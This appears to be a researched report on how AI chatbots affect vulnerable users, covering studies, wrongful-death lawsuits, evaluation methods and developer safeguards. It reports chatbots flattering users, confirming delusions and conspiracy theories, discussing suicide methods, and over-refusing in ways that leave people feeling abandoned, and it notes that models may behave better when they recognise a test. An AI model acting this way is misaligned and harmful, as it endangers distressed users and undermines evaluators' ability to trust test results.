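In a 2025 analysis, Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional, a category that included relationship advice, counselling and companionship. Users tended to sound slightly more positive by the end of these conversations, but Anthropic could not tell whether the improvement lasted.

A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used an automatic tool to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 conversations showed that the user was severely vulnerable. Although these shares are close to OpenAI's, they are not comparable, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted users over a week.

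In some of these conversations, Claude agreed with elaborate stories of persecution or with users' claims to a grand spiritual identity, using emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED". Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a chat record rarely shows what a person did next. But some users had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written.

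This is more direct evidence of a mechanism than a correlation between heavy use and loneliness is, because the record contains the chatbot's own words. It still does not show how the person would have fared without Claude. Psychiatrists' case reports of delusions that developed during long chatbot conversations have the same limitation: they can describe in detail how one patient became ill, but they include no comparison with a similar patient who did not use a chatbot.

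Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Potentially harmful conversations became more common over that period, especially after May 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers could not identify its cause. Different people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

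Users rated the potentially harmful conversations more positively than average. People may like being told that their suspicions are correct, so high ratings are poor evidence that a chatbot is good for its users.

### The lawsuits

Families who sue over a relative's death claim that chatbot use caused it. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in California in August 2025, after he died by suicide that April at age 16. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

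OpenAI denied in a court filing that November that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that his suicidal thoughts had begun before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use by getting around safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The first argument raises a problem that researchers also face when they study groups of users, because distress that came before chatbot use might have led to the same outcome anyway. But a chatbot can make an existing illness worse, so his earlier suicidal thoughts do not show that ChatGPT played no part. Even if ChatGPT did urge him to seek help that often, its other replies could still have done harm.

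Many more cases have followed. In June 2026, another parent accused OpenAI of not doing enough to prevent a child's suicide (Washenko, 2026, *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*). The following month, a Californian with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had driven him deeper into delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

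*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, in separate complaints filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good reason that its products were safe. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions and promoted suicide or failed to discourage it. They also argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent.

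The states may have an easier case to prove than the families. A family has to connect ChatGPT with a particular death, while a state might succeed by proving that OpenAI misled its customers about a known danger.

As of October 2026, courts in nine states were due to consider many of the same claims. In California, a coordinated proceeding already included many of Tech Justice Law's dozen earlier cases, and the group expected its new ones to join them. The complaints remain allegations, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose the passages that best support their case. But the lawsuits could produce evidence that no research trial has, because they concern teenagers and people who were already seriously ill, and because courts can order OpenAI to hand over complete conversations.

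## How do developers test a chatbot's replies to people in distress?

To find problems before users come to harm, developers send a model messages from invented or past users in distress and grade its replies. These tests aim to measure typical behaviour. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an August update to ChatGPT, explains that the company therefore ran the mental health tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers the vast majority of use, but ran the capability tests at maximum effort.

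OpenAI and Anthropic usually test the model without the product's filters or standing instructions. The scores therefore reflect how the model behaves on its own, and the finished product may do better.

### Single messages

In the simplest test, the model answers one message with no conversation before it. In December 2025, Anthropic described three groups of such messages about suicide and self-harm. Some are clearly dangerous, such as a person in crisis asking for methods. Others are harmless, such as questions about research on suicide prevention. The rest are ambiguous, including requests for fiction and hints of distress. The harmless messages are necessary because a model that refused to discuss suicide at all would do perfectly on the dangerous ones.

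Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly dangerous requests, compared with 97.2% for the older Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of the harmless ones. These scores leave little room for the test to measure further improvement.

Outside researchers have built similar tests. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues assembled more than 2,000 user messages from 12 public datasets and sorted them into six kinds of crisis. Researchers can easily compare many models on a shared set of messages, but developers can also train their models to do well on it.

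A single message is often not enough to tell whether someone is at risk. A request for help with a farewell letter is ordinary from someone changing jobs, but alarming from someone who wrote an hour earlier that life was not worth living.

### Fixed conversations

To test a reply in context, a developer can give the model a whole conversation and have it write only the next reply. OpenAI does this in its Production Benchmarks, which use difficult examples from real use. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. Astra did significantly better on these than earlier models.

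Tests of longer conversations reveal failures that tests of single messages miss. In these conversations, Anthropic checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers help without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. Opus 4.1 handled nearly all the dangerous single messages well but responded appropriately in only 56% of the multi-turn scenarios, compared with 86% for Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5. Part of the drop from single-message scores comes from the stricter criteria, since a reply to a single message has fewer ways to go wrong.

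### Continuing a conversation that has gone wrong

Conversations written for a test may be tidier than real ones, so Anthropic also has a newer model continue real conversations that users shared through its feedback button. The earlier replies in these conversations came from older Claude models, which sometimes handled the user badly. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so the test measures whether it can respond well even when the earlier replies were bad.

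In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for Opus 4.1. Scores on sycophancy were much lower, with Opus 4.5 correcting course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the small Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training it to push back more, sometimes to a degree users could find excessive. The low scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not select these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction.

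OpenAI's offline tests are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models, according to its system card for GPT-5.1.

*DelusionEval* (2026) uses real episodes in which people came to psychological harm. It found that models gave harmful replies substantially more often when they were given more of the earlier conversation. This is direct evidence of drift, the tendency of a model's behaviour to get worse as a conversation goes on. Larger or newer models were not consistently better. But the test starts after the damage has begun, and a better model might have prevented the rest of the conversation by disagreeing with the user at the fifth message.

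### Simulated users

In a user simulation, another model plays the person in distress and reacts to each of the chatbot's replies. Suppose the simulated user suspects that a neighbour is leaving coded messages in the rubbish. The chatbot replies that this must be frightening, and the user takes that as agreement. The user asks for help decoding the messages, and the chatbot suggests looking for patterns. Each reply seems only slightly worse than the one before, but after thirty messages the two are planning how to confront the neighbour. A prewritten conversation can't reveal this gradual escalation because the user's messages don't respond to what the chatbot writes.

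Anthropic uses one Claude model to play out a scenario over dozens of exchanges and another to grade the transcript, and people check some of the grades. On this test, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. These scores are relative, so they do not measure how often either behaviour occurred. Anthropic also released a public version of the tool, called Petri. In November 2025, the 4.5 models did better on Petri's sycophancy test than the other leading models Anthropic tried.

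Opus 4.5 did very well in new conversations and badly when it took over a sycophantic one. A developer that published only one of these results would mislead readers.

Even in a simulation, testers can miss drift if they report only an average. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with nearly the same overall level of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. For example, two chatbots might each support a delusion in 5 of 20 replies, one at scattered points and the other in the last five. The second is more worrying because its support has become consistent, and the user is likely to return for more of it.

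Researchers have also made the simulated users more varied. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes SIM-VAIL, which combines five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want from the conversation. Researchers from several universities, UK AISI and Microsoft AI used the resulting 30 profiles to test nine chatbots in 810 conversations, and found that chatbots could reinforce harmful patterns of thought. But the conversations had at most ten turns, far fewer than the ones that worry clinicians most. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) simulated patients with alcohol problems whose thoughts and feelings change during therapy sessions with a chatbot.

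A simulated user may still write more clearly than a real person in crisis, or be easier to calm down. Outside testers also usually reach a model through its programming interface, not the public app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports large differences between the two. It also reports that one programming interface produced the opposite behaviour when the researchers retested it two months later.

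### Who decides what a good reply is

Every method needs a rule for grading replies. The guides OpenAI uses to recognise distress also describe desirable and undesirable replies. Clinicians write ideal answers and judge a sample of the chatbot's replies. AI graders then apply the guides to thousands more replies than clinicians could read.

For the October 2025 update to GPT-5, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. OpenAI reports that they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. That is better than chance, but how much better depends on the share of replies they labelled undesirable. Two clinicians labelling at random would agree 50% of the time if each labelled half the replies undesirable, and 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) if each labelled 20% undesirable.

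AI graders apply a policy more consistently than a group of clinicians does, but they follow OpenAI's written interpretation and cannot resolve disagreements among clinicians. A score of 98% therefore means that an AI grader rated 98% of replies as following OpenAI's policy. A panel of clinicians might well judge some of those replies differently.

Changing the grader can also change the score. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. By then Anthropic's graders also checked whether the model referred people to crisis services, so the 64% does not necessarily mean that Opus 4.6 was worse than Opus 4.5, which had scored 86% a few months earlier.

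Graders also have to assess replies that are both good and bad. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes a large evaluation by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Transluce found that models increasingly urge users to seek support while still supplying what they asked for, such as a farewell note or a story that feeds a delusion. A grader that looked only for a helpline number would pass such a reply. Transluce scores 14 behaviours separately, so its scores can show both the good and the bad in a reply.

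### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI later wrote that the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It scored well on offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had begun evaluating its own models for it in 2022.

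OpenAI's early explanation was that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the influence that limited sycophancy. If so, the live comparison was unlikely to catch the problem, because it also relied on what users liked. User ratings had the same weakness in Anthropic's later study of Claude conversations.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when other metrics looked good. This is close to a release rule based on behaviour, which its Preparedness Framework lacks, but OpenAI did not set a passing score.

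### GPT-5 before and after October 2025

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025, it said the model gave poor replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. Two months later, OpenAI had built a harder test, and the August version of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's policy in only 27% of the mental health conversations.

The October update raised the scores sharply. OpenAI has since replaced both the models and some of the tests, so these figures are out of date.

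| Area | August GPT-5, automated test | October GPT-5, automated test | Estimated fall in bad replies in real use | Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | About 80% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two tests of replies about self-harm. The share of policy-compliant replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions.

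The update appeared to improve replies more in automated tests than in real use. In the mental health test, the share of bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 90%, but OpenAI estimated a reduction of only 65% in real conversations. The choice of test cases may explain part of this gap. OpenAI built its tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so an existing model was bound to score low and a new one had plenty of room to improve. The clinicians' figures cannot be compared directly with the others because they use a different baseline, GPT-4o.

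OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It also tested its updated models on a set of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide, and estimated that the models remained more than 95% reliable.

### OpenAI's scores in 2026

OpenAI now reports user simulations for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users are realistic but put pressure on the model. Graders check every reply in the conversation, not just the last, and the score is the share of the model's messages that follow policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, gives these results:

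| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

Newer models are not always better. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest mental health score in the table but the lowest self-harm score. Improving a model's replies to delusions may not improve its replies about suicide.

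Because OpenAI scores each message, the figures can also make it hard to tell how many conversations go wrong. At 85.6% compliance, about one message in seven breaks the policy. If the failures were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have a 79% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.856¹⁰). If they were all concentrated in the same conversations, only 14% of conversations would contain any. One bad reply among nine good ones could harm a user, so the share of conversations with a failure would be a useful second figure.

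OpenAI updated Sol for ChatGPT in August and compared it with the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The self-harm score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share of bad replies tripled. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but released the model. It had seen no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users, and it promised to keep monitoring and investigate why the two results differed.

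The live trial provides only limited reassurance because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 500 in every million messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the old model answered 1% of those badly and the new one 2%, a trial with a million messages for each model would produce about 5 bad replies from the old model and 10 from the new one. Chance could easily cause that difference. OpenAI's trial may have been much larger, which would make its result stronger evidence.

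Astra, released in September, did better than Sol in all three simulations. OpenAI's cheaper models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out later that month and did about as well as the GPT-5.6 models they succeeded.

In August OpenAI also began publishing six tests for users under 18. OpenAI gave the updated Sol these scores:

- Self-harm: 98.7%
- Sexual content: 97.1%
- Emotional reliance: 92.1%
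- Gore: 87.2%
- Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges: 86.5%
- Eating disorders: 80.8%

Astra improved on Sol in all six areas. It improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and challenges, the two areas where Sol had done worst in August. OpenAI left its protections for teenagers on during the Astra tests.

### Why the scores are not failure rates

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they are difficult, so a score of 85.6% does not mean that ChatGPT answers one in seven suicidal users badly. The score helps to compare models, but it is weak evidence of how often they reply badly in everyday use.

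*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations to estimate how often a new model will fail in ordinary use. The company takes a representative sample of recent conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Graders then count how many of the new replies break the rules. After the release, OpenAI can compare its forecast with the actual failure rate.

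GPT-5.6 Sol was forecast to break the mental health policy in about 0.02% of all replies, or 1 in 5,000, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5, a reduction of roughly 40%. In the user simulations, which were a harder test, the share of bad mental health replies fell from 18% to 0.9%, a reduction of 95%. The simulations therefore greatly overstated the improvement ordinary users would notice. The 0.02% figure doesn't measure how often the model fails people in distress, because most of the replies had nothing to do with mental health.

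Across 20 kinds of bad behaviour, OpenAI's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and occasionally by a factor of about 10. They also predicted large changes better than the hard tests did. Replaying conversations also helps because models often recognise artificial tests and may behave better in them. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests.

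The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and some of the most serious failures may be that rare. It also generates only one new reply, so it cannot show how a conversation would have gone differently with the new model. Developers therefore still need the hard tests.

### Anthropic's recent models

Anthropic's 2026 results are more mixed than readers might have expected from its December post. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In July, it found that Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing and the other areas it tests, but that Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when the model was trying to reduce harm.

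In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. This result covers all the areas in Anthropic's usage policy, not just mental health. In multi-turn tests, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5.

Anthropic has also begun to test replies about disordered eating separately from those about suicide and self-harm, according to its system cards. The separation makes sense because the dangerous requests look different. Asking how to eat less is ordinary for most people but can be a symptom for someone with anorexia.

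### What outside tests add

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish a comparable series of scores, so readers must rely on outside tests to compare them with OpenAI and Anthropic.

In April 2026, researchers from City University of New York and King's College London tested five chatbots by simulating a user with psychosis. OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o often reinforced delusions, while Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 responded more safely. The difference between the two OpenAI models suggests that a developer can reduce the problem. Kirgis and colleagues also found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o, although the updated models still behaved badly at substantial rates.

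An evaluation of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI used accounts set up as teenagers. Futurism reports that the chatbots did better in short exchanges that mentioned suicide or self-harm openly, but did not reliably detect less obvious signs of anxiety, eating disorders, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia.

Transluce's much larger evaluation, published in August 2026, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns from them, but not the chats themselves. Transluce also worked with Google. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the evaluation covered 77 model versions and that some older models reinforced delusional thinking in up to 82% of simulated conversations.

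Transluce found that the leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most still helped too readily with tasks, such as writing suicide-related fiction, when the user's distress should have been apparent.

This seems to conflict with *DelusionEval*, published the same month, which found no consistent improvement in newer models. The results may differ because Transluce's models took part in the conversation from the start, whereas *DelusionEval* draws on real episodes that had already caused harm. Opus 4.5 showed the same contrast in Anthropic's sycophancy tests. Recent models may have become much better at not starting delusional conversations, but not equally good at getting out of them.

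### Following the policy and helping the person

Critics can object that all these tests measure whether a reply follows a policy, not how it affects the person who reads it. Medical researchers can test whether a drug lowers blood pressure, instead of whether it prevents strokes, because other trials have linked blood pressure to strokes. No published study appears to have linked a chatbot's test scores to its users' later health.

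A reply can also follow a policy and still cause harm. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws from the conversation when someone mentions suicide may make them feel dismissed or abandoned, and less willing to seek help again. A score that counts only forbidden content might rate this withdrawal as safe. Anthropic's tests reduce this problem by also penalising over-refusal.

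Besides scoring its models on tests, OpenAI has outside clinicians review its definitions and judge replies, and it measures real conversations after each release. These checks are a good response to the worry that a model behaves well only in tests, but they don't fully resolve it, because OpenAI grades the real conversations against the same kind of policy it uses in tests. A developer also usually cannot see what a person does after closing the app.

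Clinicians can tell without a trial that a reply is dangerous if it explains a method of suicide or agrees that a neighbour is sending coded messages. The missing evidence matters much more for emotional reliance. OpenAI trains its models to encourage lonely users to spend time with other people, but a user may ignore that advice or feel rejected by it. Developers could study this ethically by randomly assigning people to two versions of a chatbot that both follow the policy and asking them weeks later how often they had seen their friends. Kirk and colleagues used a similar design to study warm and cold chatbots.

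## What do developers do to protect vulnerable users, and does it work?

Developers can protect a distressed user by training the model, watching for signs of a crisis during a conversation, and changing the app's design. OpenAI and Anthropic have published evidence that some of these measures improve a chatbot's replies. Neither company appears to have shown that any of them makes users less suicidal, deluded or dependent.

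### Training the model

Anthropic trains Claude by rewarding appropriate replies about suicide and self-harm. It decides what is appropriate by combining people's feedback on how Claude should behave with examples based on its view of Claude's ideal character. Relying on feedback alone would be risky because users often like flattery, as OpenAI discovered after it added user ratings to the training of GPT-4o.

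OpenAI has published more evidence for training its models to respond better than for any of its other protections. This includes an estimated 65 to 80% fall in bad replies after its October 2025 update to GPT-5. It did not measure what happened to the users who read the replies.

Users under 18 get stricter rules. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The nonprofit Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts on test accounts before and after OpenAI launched this teen version in August. The nonprofit's report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, says that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay but still talked like a friend when testers treated it like a person. Friendliness is harder to define and forbid than explicit content, since the same warm sentence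 may comfort one teenager and make another more attached to the chatbot.

### How Claude Mythos 5 got worse

A new model can also behave worse than its predecessor. In Anthropic's user simulations about suicide and self-harm, published in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 behaved appropriately throughout 54% of conversations, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview and 74% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5 still answered 99.7% of risky single messages safely, so the weakness appeared only in longer exchanges.

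These scores have wide margins of error, 14 points either way for Mythos 5 and 13 for Mythos Preview. Margins of that size suggest about 50 test conversations per model, and the drop from 70% to 54% could be chance. However, Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker overall. (Mythos Preview's 94% in April came from an earlier version of the tests, so it is not comparable.)

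The experts found that Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin with a red marker. Clinicians disagree about this advice, and Anthropic writes that nobody has shown it to reduce the urge to self-harm. Mythos 5 was also more likely to give users a diagnosis they had not mentioned, for example by describing their distress as depression. Like Mythos Preview, it sometimes endorsed self-harm as a way of coping or supported a user's decision to avoid professional help. However, when a user insisted that nothing would ever change, it was better at acknowledging the feeling without agreeing.

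Anthropic responded by rewriting the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Fable 5, the public version of the same model, behaved appropriately in 58% of conversations without a system prompt and in 96% with the new one. That rise is far too large to be chance, but it reflects the effect of the whole prompt, not only of the changes. Fable 5 refused 0.45% of harmless messages about suicide with the prompt, a small increase from none without it.

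The new prompt reduced the substitution advice and the unrequested diagnoses, but only partly stopped the model from supporting users who avoided professional help. It had less effect on replies that endorsed self-harm as a way of coping, which Anthropic said it would consider addressing in training.

The fix also applies only to Anthropic's app. Many other companies pay to build tutoring, support or companionship products on Claude through its programming interface. These companies write their own system prompts, so their users benefit only if those prompts include similar instructions. A product without them may behave much more like the version that scored 58%.

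For example, the claude.ai system prompt directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline, but without that prompt the model may still recommend one that has closed. Anthropic publishes its prompts, so other companies can copy them. It also encourages developers to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress, but it doesn't require them to, and a small company may never see this advice, which is on page 80 of a system card. Better training would protect users of every product built on the model.

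### Noticing a crisis during a conversation

Anthropic runs a classifier on claude.ai that flags possible suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide or self-harm. It triggers a banner that lets users chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find services in their country. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a helpline network in more than 170 countries. Anthropic has not said how many at-risk users the classifier misses, or how many people who see the banner contact anyone.

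There is some evidence that the helplines themselves help callers. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould et al., 2007) found that suicidal callers became less suicidal during the call, although the study had no comparison group. A helpline banner can have this benefit only if the user calls.

ChatGPT often fails to refer users to help, according to Common Sense Media's tests. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then checked whether ChatGPT named a hotline, a specific kind of professional or at least a general medical resource. After the teen version launched, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists considered necessary.

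That result looks much worse than the 98.7% that OpenAI reported for replies to teenagers about self-harm in August. The two tests measure different things, because a reply can follow OpenAI's policy without giving the referral a psychiatrist would want. Common Sense Media also covered conditions other than self-harm. Its before-and-after comparison is less reliable than its overall finding, since OpenAI may have changed the model between July and late September.

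In September 2025, OpenAI also began sending messages that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering and which OpenAI considered better at following safety rules. Anthropic does the reverse in cybersecurity, passing suspicious requests to a weaker model so that potential attackers get less help.

Some paying customers objected that they had chosen GPT-4o and were getting replies from a different model without being told. OpenAI answered that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Someone in distress is unlikely to ask which model is replying. OpenAI has not published a separate estimate of how much this switching helps.

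A classifier that checks only one conversation can miss someone who reveals a plan on Monday and asks a harmless-looking question on Tuesday. OpenAI has started to take warning signs from recent chats into account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse when recent chats suggest possible violence. OpenAI has not defined the warning signs and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

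### Breaks, parents and age checks

ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025, and the teen version also reminds users that they are talking to an AI. OpenAI has not reported whether people take the breaks. The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that reminding isolated people that their companion is not human could add to their distress, since most of them already know. No trial appears to have settled whether it does.

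Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, change some settings and receive alerts about serious danger. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) calls families' use of these controls encouraging but gives no number. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* is more pessimistic, citing experience with social media which suggests that most families do not understand or adopt parental controls. Teenagers without a linked parent still get the teen version, but nobody receives an alert about them. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact.

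Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's alerts to parents by creating more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent. Testers posed as teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, and said so explicitly within the first few messages. The conversations lasted between five minutes and an hour. None led to an alert, although OpenAI aims to send one within an hour.

Accounts with weeks of test conversations produced only four alerts. Before the teen version launched, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another arrived after three days. After the launch, two arrived within an hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell how recent the danger was.

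Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI offered another explanation, that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time, so the lack of alerts from them is weak evidence for Common Sense Media's conclusion. Others had been linked for longer, which supports the conclusion, but the group did not say how many. Either way, a parent who links an account during a crisis may wrongly assume that the alerts already work.

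More alerts would not always be better, because an alert to an abusive parent could put a teenager in danger. One of the invented teenagers told ChatGPT that the abusive father she lived with would hurt her if he found out. OpenAI limits what it shares with parents, which protects teenagers' privacy but makes the alerts harder to act on.

All the teen protections depend on OpenAI knowing who is a teenager. Its age prediction system uses the age of the account, when and how the person uses it, what they talk about and the age they gave. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the teen version, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). In Common Sense Media's tests, however, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

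The system can also mistake adults for teenagers. OpenAI has not published its error rates, but suppose 10% of users are under 18, and the system recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, it would miss 10 teenagers and put 90 teenagers and 45 adults in the teen version, so a third of the people in that version would be adults. Adults can correct a mistake by confirming their age through Persona, an outside verification company, but they then have to give personal information to another business to use the chatbot normally.

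### OpenAI's October 2026 announcement

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced new protections that mostly concern violence against other people. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they show no violent intent, and will give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks. OpenAI also said it had strengthened age prediction, which now keeps checking for new signals. Common Sense Media finished its work in September, so the current age prediction system may be better than the one it tested.

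ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation with someone who is fixated on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending the chat makes sense when the main danger is to someone else, but a suicidal user could experience it as abandonment. OpenAI did not announce this measure as a response to suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It says these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as examples. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the system works well, flags too many people or misses most of the danger.

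OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, which may fill some of these gaps. The first is planned for early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" on violence prevention and other community safety issues, but it has not committed to particular figures, such as error rates for age prediction, or said whether the report will cover suicide, delusions or emotional reliance.

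The published evidence on the individual measures is uneven, and none of it follows users' health:

| Measure | What the published evidence covers |
|---|---|
| Training on distress | Share of bad replies, in tests and in real use |
| System prompt on claude.ai | Share of simulated conversations handled well, with and without it |
| Crisis referrals | Outside test of ChatGPT; no count of users who sought help |
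| Moving chats to another model | No separate results |
| Break reminders | No results |
| Parental controls | "Encouraging" use, without a number |
| Alerts to parents | Small outside test |
| Age prediction | Small outside test; no error rates |
| Limits on sexual and romantic roleplay | Outside test of replies |
| Referrals to police | A total and two news reports |

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

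Anthropic requires claude.ai users to be at least 18 and to affirm this when they sign up. If someone later mentions being younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables it if the user turns out to be a minor. In December 2025 the company was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage.

A ban is simpler than a teen version, but it protects only the minors Anthropic detects, and those minors can go to another chatbot. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues against this approach, comparing it to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until adulthood. It adds that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That is a good reason to give teenagers a study tool, but a weaker reason to give them a chatbot that will also discuss their loneliness.

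Google lets children under 13 use its chatbot, Gemini, through accounts that parents manage and can switch off. In 2025 it also began estimating American users' ages from data such as their searches and the kinds of videos they watch. Google usually has years of such data, which may make its estimates more accurate, but many people would find this use of their history intrusive.

Meta has restricted its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed romantic conversations with children, and Meta then changed the rules. In October it announced controls that would let parents block one-on-one chats with the characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready, while keeping its general assistant available.

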